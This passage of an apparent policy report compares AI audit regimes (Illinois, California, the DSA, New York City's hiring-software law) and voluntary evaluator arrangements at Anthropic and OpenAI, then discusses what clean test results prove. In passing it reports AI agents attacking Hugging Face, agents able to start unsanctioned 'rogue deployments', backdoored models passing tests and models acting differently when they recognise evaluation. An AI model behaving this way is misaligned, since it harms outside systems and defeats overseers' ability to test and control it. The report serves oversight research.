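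An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, or an individual from auditing a former employer. But the audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

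### Whether "materials" include the model

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Act does not define "materials", and the audit clause does not mention access to a model.

Most of the clause's wording suggests access to documents. Its only example is the unredacted version of anything the developer has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to review materials on its premises. A developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need access to the model because test logs and signed approvals are enough to show whether the developer followed its framework.

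An auditor could reply that the clause contains the words "including, but not limited to", and that checking signatures does not require expertise in frontier model safety. Auditing standards also give more weight to evidence that the auditor obtains directly. If the framework promises a particular test, rerunning part of it may be the best way to check whether the logs are accurate.

The auditor's argument is strongest for claims that the auditor cannot verify from records, such as that customers are using the same version that passed the test. It is much weaker if the auditor wants to use harder test questions than the company did, because the Act does not require an assessment of whether the company's test was hard enough.

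The Act therefore gives auditors a clear right to records but probably leaves access to the model to negotiation. If the company refuses a request, the auditor has no right to sue under the Act, but can describe the refusal in the report or decline to certify the results. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, perhaps by arguing that an audit done without the necessary materials does not meet the law's requirements. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of its revenue.

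### What Illinois officials receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency. It may redact information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years afterward.

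The Act gives the state no right to the full report. Officials can request access under a separate clause, but only "with redactions", which adds little to the copy they already have. Yet the Act also shields any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests. The legislature evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps because a company volunteered it or the Attorney General demanded it in a lawsuit. Otherwise, officials must rely on the developer's judgement about what to remove, even when the removed passage describes the developer's own breach.

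### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act, but added an audit requirement. The California and New York laws require no audit and rely on what developers disclose about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports among the usual duties under such laws.

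SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and how much outside evaluators took part in testing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. Neither makes a developer hire one.

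SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation, which must take account of technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but its fee may not depend on the result. The law sets rules for these organisations but expressly does not require anyone to engage one or undergo an audit. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments of AI risk.

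A company might still want an audit as protection in court. Under early drafts of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

California legislators also narrowed the audit's scope from the AI model to the company's management of it. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered audits of an AI system or model to verify that it complied with the law. Another draft covered audits of whether the system met minimum requirements for safety or reliability. The final text covers only an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

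AB 1405 uses the same definition. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts such an audit from 1 January 2029 must be registered with the state. An outside group that only tests a model for dangerous capabilities would probably not need to register, since it would not be auditing internal controls.

The law's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the client. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the client during the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there in the 12 months after the audit.

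The auditor must give the client a report that states the results, the evidence for them and any material gaps in access, but need not give the report to anyone else. The report can therefore show that the company withheld its models, but the auditor has no right to see them. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy many of these requirements, which gives them an advantage over firms that specialise in testing.

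### The federal draft

The Great American AI Act would require a deeper audit than any of these state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that section 112 of the Act would make large frontier developers hire independent verification organisations licensed by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These organisations would audit each developer twice a year, and again whenever the Center's director asked, and the director would receive a report after each audit.

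These auditors would verify compliance, as in Illinois, and judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An auditor could therefore criticise the biology test that asks each question only once, even if the company had followed its own procedure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would have full access to company records, personnel and systems. The word "systems" covers models much more naturally than "materials" does.

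The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defends the draft's use of private auditors by arguing that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can draw on the same innovation as the laboratories. The government would still decide which auditors hold a licence, and an auditor that missed obvious problems would presumably risk losing it. Someone would also have to define an "acceptable" level of risk.

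The draft is not law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for public comment on 4 June 2026. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that they had given no timetable for introducing a bill, and DLA Piper (2026) still called it a discussion draft on 22 July. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar system would work there.

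The main dispute is over the draft's limits on state regulation. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Its own audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress passed the draft soon, it could block Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit was due. In a statement that MeriTalk quoted, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called restricting the states "a generational mistake". Illinois wrote its Act to work alongside a federal law. A developer can comply with the Act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict.

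### New York City's Local Law 144

The Illinois Act is the only American law on frontier AI developers that requires a third-party audit. DLA Piper calls it the only American AI law with that requirement, but New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since July 2023.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or selects candidates for a job or promotion and "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has conducted a bias audit of it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that tests, among other things, whether the tool affects people differently by sex, race or ethnicity. An auditor does not qualify as independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a financial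 interest in the employer or the vendor.

The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

Suppose an employer's software screens 600 applicants, all of them White or Black, and selects 190 for interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
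| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.50 |

The software selects 36.7% of men and 26.7% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.73. By race alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.71. The rules also require figures for combinations of sex and race, and here Black women are selected at half the rate of White men. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

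Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, although American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 may publish the figure and keep using the tool under this law, but other laws against discrimination still apply. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good workers, since software that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.00.

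The calculation needs only data on the candidates and the results. The auditor need not examine the software's code or how it reaches a score, and cannot demand to see either. This makes the audit cheap and easy to compare with other audits, but an auditor who finds a poor ratio may be unable to explain it.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used software that the law covers, and others may have concluded that their tool was exempt because a human made the real decision. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies and need not publish that judgement, so an outsider cannot distinguish an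 exempt employer from one that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The city has done little to find out whether companies comply with the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

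Employers have a financial incentive not to publish their audit results. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each. Each day of use counts separately, so the fines can add up, but an employer that is never inspected pays nothing. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 gives rejected candidates evidence for a much more expensive discrimination claim.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

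The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and remove content. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Under Article 37, they must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

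The platform must give the auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer their questions. It may not hamper their work or try to influence it improperly. These rights are much broader than a right to materials. A private auditor still cannot force a platform to grant access, but the Commission can fine a platform that obstructs the audit.

To be independent, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. No firm may conduct these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee must not depend on the result.

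The Commission's detailed rules, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, require reasonable assurance. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform used.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the platform does well elsewhere. The auditor must recommend changes unless the overall opinion is positive. The platform then has one month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The Commission and the national regulator receive the full report. The platform may remove confidential information only from the version it publishes.

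Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024 and the second a year later. Several of the first audits ended in a negative overall opinion, which is some evidence that a firm chosen and paid by a platform will report failures when the law requires a conclusion on each duty. But the overall opinion is a crude measure, because a platform that broke one rule gets the same negative opinion as one that broke ten.

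Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits*, objected that some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors have a reason to hold back, since the Commission might soon contradict them. But readers then learn least about the duties where compliance is most in doubt. They may also wait a long time for the Commission's own conclusion. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA.

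Holznagel also criticised the benchmarks auditors applied. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but does not say how much harm a platform must prevent. Under the Commission's rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor may reject them, but needs better ones to replace them. Even with access to every document, an auditor would still have to decide how many children may come across harmful videos before a safeguard counts as ineffective.

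### The position each law adopts

Illinois follows accountants in treating an audit as an examination of controls and records. California's two laws define an audit the same way but don't require one. An Illinois auditor could meet the Act's terms without querying a model, which would be less technical work than Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-1, their lowest assurance level. Whether auditors do more will depend largely on their contracts with developers for the first audits in 2028, when both sides must agree on what "materials" means.

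The federal draft comes closest to requiring a technical test with non-public access, because auditors could access a developer's systems and would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Local Law 144 also requires a technical measurement, but only of the software's results, without access to the software itself.

The Digital Services Act mainly requires an audit of controls and records, with a higher level of assurance and enough access for technical tests. The Commission, which enforces the Act, can use the private auditor's full report to decide where to investigate with its own powers, much as it can use a developer's documents under the AI Act.

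## What AI developers have agreed to

Developers have also accepted outside scrutiny that no law requires. In September 2026, six technology companies promised at the White House to work with external auditors or evaluators. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies. The terms of these agreements depend on what each side could negotiate, and a company can decline to renew them. The table compares four of these agreements using the five questions for an audit clause.

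| Question | White House accord | METR's team inside Anthropic | Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against what criteria? | Whether the company's controls work as intended | METR's own judgement of risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models undermine their developer's control | None; seven questions about one incident |
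| On what evidence? | Unspecified | Internal tools and talks with staff, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, and talks with approved staff | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files from AI agents, and answers from staff |
| By whom? | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff | Three researchers |
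| Reported to whom? | A committee of the company's board | The public, with limited redactions | The public, with redactions | OpenAI first, then the public with redactions |
| With what right to insist? | None | None in law; METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified | None in law; Apollo can publish the limits on its work | None in law; the investigators could publish the scope and terms |

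### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. National Law Review and Business Standard describe its four layers in similar terms:

- The company's own controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems.
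- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer is close to what accountants mean by an audit, because it examines the company's controls. An accounting firm could do this from logs and interviews, without testing a model. The words "or evaluator" also allow organisations such as METR, which usually test models, to do the work. But an evaluator must assess the controls too, so a report on a model's abilities alone would arguably not be enough.

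National Law Review notes that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence or methods, and no duty to publish their reports. The government does not choose or approve the auditors, no agency supervises the companies, and companies face no penalty for breaking their promise. The public may have to take a company's word that it passed. Desai, whose firm sells assessments of this kind, asked who would audit the AI auditors.

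The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also aim to meet by 31 January. CNA's account names no auditor. The standards due in January concern the companies' controls, so they may still leave the auditor's work undefined.

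The White House statement also described a broader task for the auditor than checking controls. It said the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", which seems to call for a paid appointment. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, so nobody can hire it in the ordinary sense. Anthropic and OpenAI both present their embedded evaluators as part of complying with the accord, but they may need to appoint someone else to do what the White House described.

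### Testing by the American and British institutes

The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and work with it on research into how to measure and reduce the models' risks. The institute described the work as research, testing and evaluation. In 2025 the American government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British government renamed its counterpart the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

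OpenAI gave some details of this access in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). It said it had worked with both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". The outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final launch candidates, so they could begin before OpenAI had finished the model. OpenAI reports their findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, "where possible and relevant".

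That last condition lets OpenAI decide which findings appear in its own documents. The institutes are public bodies with no commercial stake in the result, but their tests follow no agreed criteria, so a reader of a system card cannot treat the tests as an audit opinion on the company.

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts that order with the September accord, which the law firm sees as a move towards what the president called corporate "self-policing". The two can operate together, so that government staff test a model and a private auditor checks the developer's controls, but a developer may refuse either.

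### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

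The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI and was not tied to the release of a product. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

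METR states that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, so a reader cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective.

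METR's wish to keep good relations with the companies also affected the text. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An accountant might leave out such claims too, but would have professional standards to cite in defending the decision.

Companies have not always given up the right to approve what evaluators publish. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. At the top of its post about the test, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

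METR planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October. This second exercise is probably METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, which took place in the same months and examined only Anthropic.

### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company invited METR and Redwood Research, an American organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

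The three investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but they ended up working there for six days over three visits. They raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days to clarify these and run more experiments. They pointed out gaps in the data in their second report, and OpenAI invited them for another two days and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

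The agreement listed seven questions, all about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and conversations with OpenAI staff. They could not read so many long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

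The investigators did not cover several questions that a regulator would probably ask first. Greenblatt's (2026) summary lists how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, how good OpenAI's own investigation was and how OpenAI plans to prevent another attack. The investigators also did not examine earlier misbehaviour in training or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

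OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, except the high-level scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

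Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Some wanted neutral investigators with the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, if necessary under a law that applies after any serious incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a "third-party assessment" that informed the company's own analysis. Readers must rely mainly on that report for an explanation of why OpenAI's safeguards failed. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

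The terms also fell short of what METR itself recommends. According to The Decoder, METR says that in a thorough investigation, investigators must be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

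The investigators defend quick, narrow inquiries as a way to establish basic facts that the public would otherwise hear only from the company. They credit OpenAI with providing more data each time they found a gap, and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They disclose that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

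The defence is convincing on the seven questions, because the report explains what evidence the investigators had and what was missing. But the defence does not answer the critics' complaint about scope, since a careful account of how the agents organised the attack gives little assurance that OpenAI could stop another.

### METR's later work at Anthropic

Anthropic's models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. By early October METR was investigating those incidents too, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. In the following weeks METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The terms of the two reviews differed greatly.

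*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

The second was a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic supplied data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

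Anthropic could again redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The redactions limited how precisely METR could publish its estimates of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still partly disagrees with Anthropic. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

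### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a larger promise, separate from the reviews of the risk report. He committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, warned that the evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

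Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, which it pays and which was already its commercial partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a second team, made up of six METR staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. The team has company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the team's members as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

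The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company may share these details after internal approval if an assessment really needs them. The team must also keep its work confidential from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

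METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered. These terms give Anthropic less control than METR accepted in its other work that year.

| METR's work in 2026 | Company | What the company could do before publication |
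|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redact non-public information about itself, or leave silently before approving any disclosure |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI | Withhold approval of the post |
| Investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, August | OpenAI | Redact any non-public information |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October | Anthropic | Veto the review or redact any part |
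| Review of the section on automated research, November | Anthropic | Redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, from October | Anthropic | Require redactions in narrow, preset categories |

Not every evaluator at Anthropic has these rights, and Infobae describes three tiers. Organisations in the lowest, such as SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the system. Readers told only that "independent evaluators" examined an Anthropic model therefore can't tell whether the company could have suppressed the result.

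Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputes the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says. He points out that a large bank has teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. Bank examiners also come from an authority that the bank cannot dismiss. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and by December METR had published no assessment showing how much six people can cover with this access.

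### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models from different stages of training.

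| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment depends on agreement about its scope |
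| Transluce, a research organisation | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |

The programme is narrower than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee with a safety complaint hesitate to approach the team.

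Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits as essential.

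Other restrictions limit what the assessors may study and publish. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though thezvi considers this the main job of an embedded evaluator.

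The strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three described the new terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, and OpenAI said the dismissals concerned improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, thezvi argues, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with assessors.

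OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. thezvi, one of the critics, praises the choice of assessors and the value of the investigations, and accepts that OpenAI may be keeping its promise under the White House accord. The accord commits companies only to having an auditor or evaluator assess their controls, so a company can comply and still fall well short of employee-like access.

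### Checking the release claim by consent

The company that claims "We release no model until it has passed our dangerous-capability tests" could submit to any of these arrangements.

Evaluators with METR's access at Anthropic would be well placed to check the claim. They could ask engineers when each model reached customers, find the test results in the company's systems and look for models launched before they were tested. They could not see customer data, so they might miss a model supplied quietly to one client unless an employee mentioned it. If they found an early launch, they could disclose it publicly without the company's approval.

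In the first phase of OpenAI's programme, neither Apollo nor Transluce has the task of comparing test dates with launch dates. Apollo might discover that a model had behaved badly during internal use, and Transluce might conclude that OpenAI's tests were too easy. Transluce's planned 2027 assessment would come closer to making the comparison, since OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its decisions to release a model.

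An auditor under the White House accord could test whether the software lock on releases had worked throughout the year and report every override to the board committee. The accord would not require anyone to tell the public.

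## How much access an auditor needs

Outside evaluators' access has ranged from using a model as a customer would to working in the developer's offices. Developers resist deeper access because it could expose their secrets, so it matters whether an auditor can reach a sound conclusion from a model's outputs and the company's documents or must also examine the model's internals.

### What a clean test proves

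Suppose an auditor sends 300 dangerous requests to a model and gets no useful help. The model may be safe, or it may fail occasionally and the auditor was lucky. If it fails on a fraction *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is

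upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Lowering the upper bound on a failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials, so an auditor would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a rate of one in a million.

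In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how well a clean result on 520 prompts, a realistic test size, distinguishes a model from one that fails half as often. If the two failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result favours the safer model by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, which is almost no evidence. Tests of this size can therefore support claims about common failures but not about rare, catastrophic ones.

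Skilled attacks can provide much more evidence than long lists of prompts. In Kaur's example, which uses invented figures, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If that attack fails once, the auditor learns as much as from roughly 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts at the lower pair of failure rates. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals to run such an attack.

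The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent, and published results often do not fit that assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reported zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply replace *n* in the formula, and nobody can calculate a bound from a "0%" reported without the number of trials.

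The trials must also resemble the requests the model will receive in use. If a model gave no useful help on any of the 200 biology questions in the earlier example, the auditor could put its failure rate below 1.5% for similar questions asked in the same way. The auditor would still know little about whether a user could get help by repeatedly rephrasing a question. A model with a backdoor could also pass any number of trials that did not include the trigger.

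The bound also fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned in roughly 9% of transcripts that it might be in a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's written reasoning about a test changed how often it acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator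 declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

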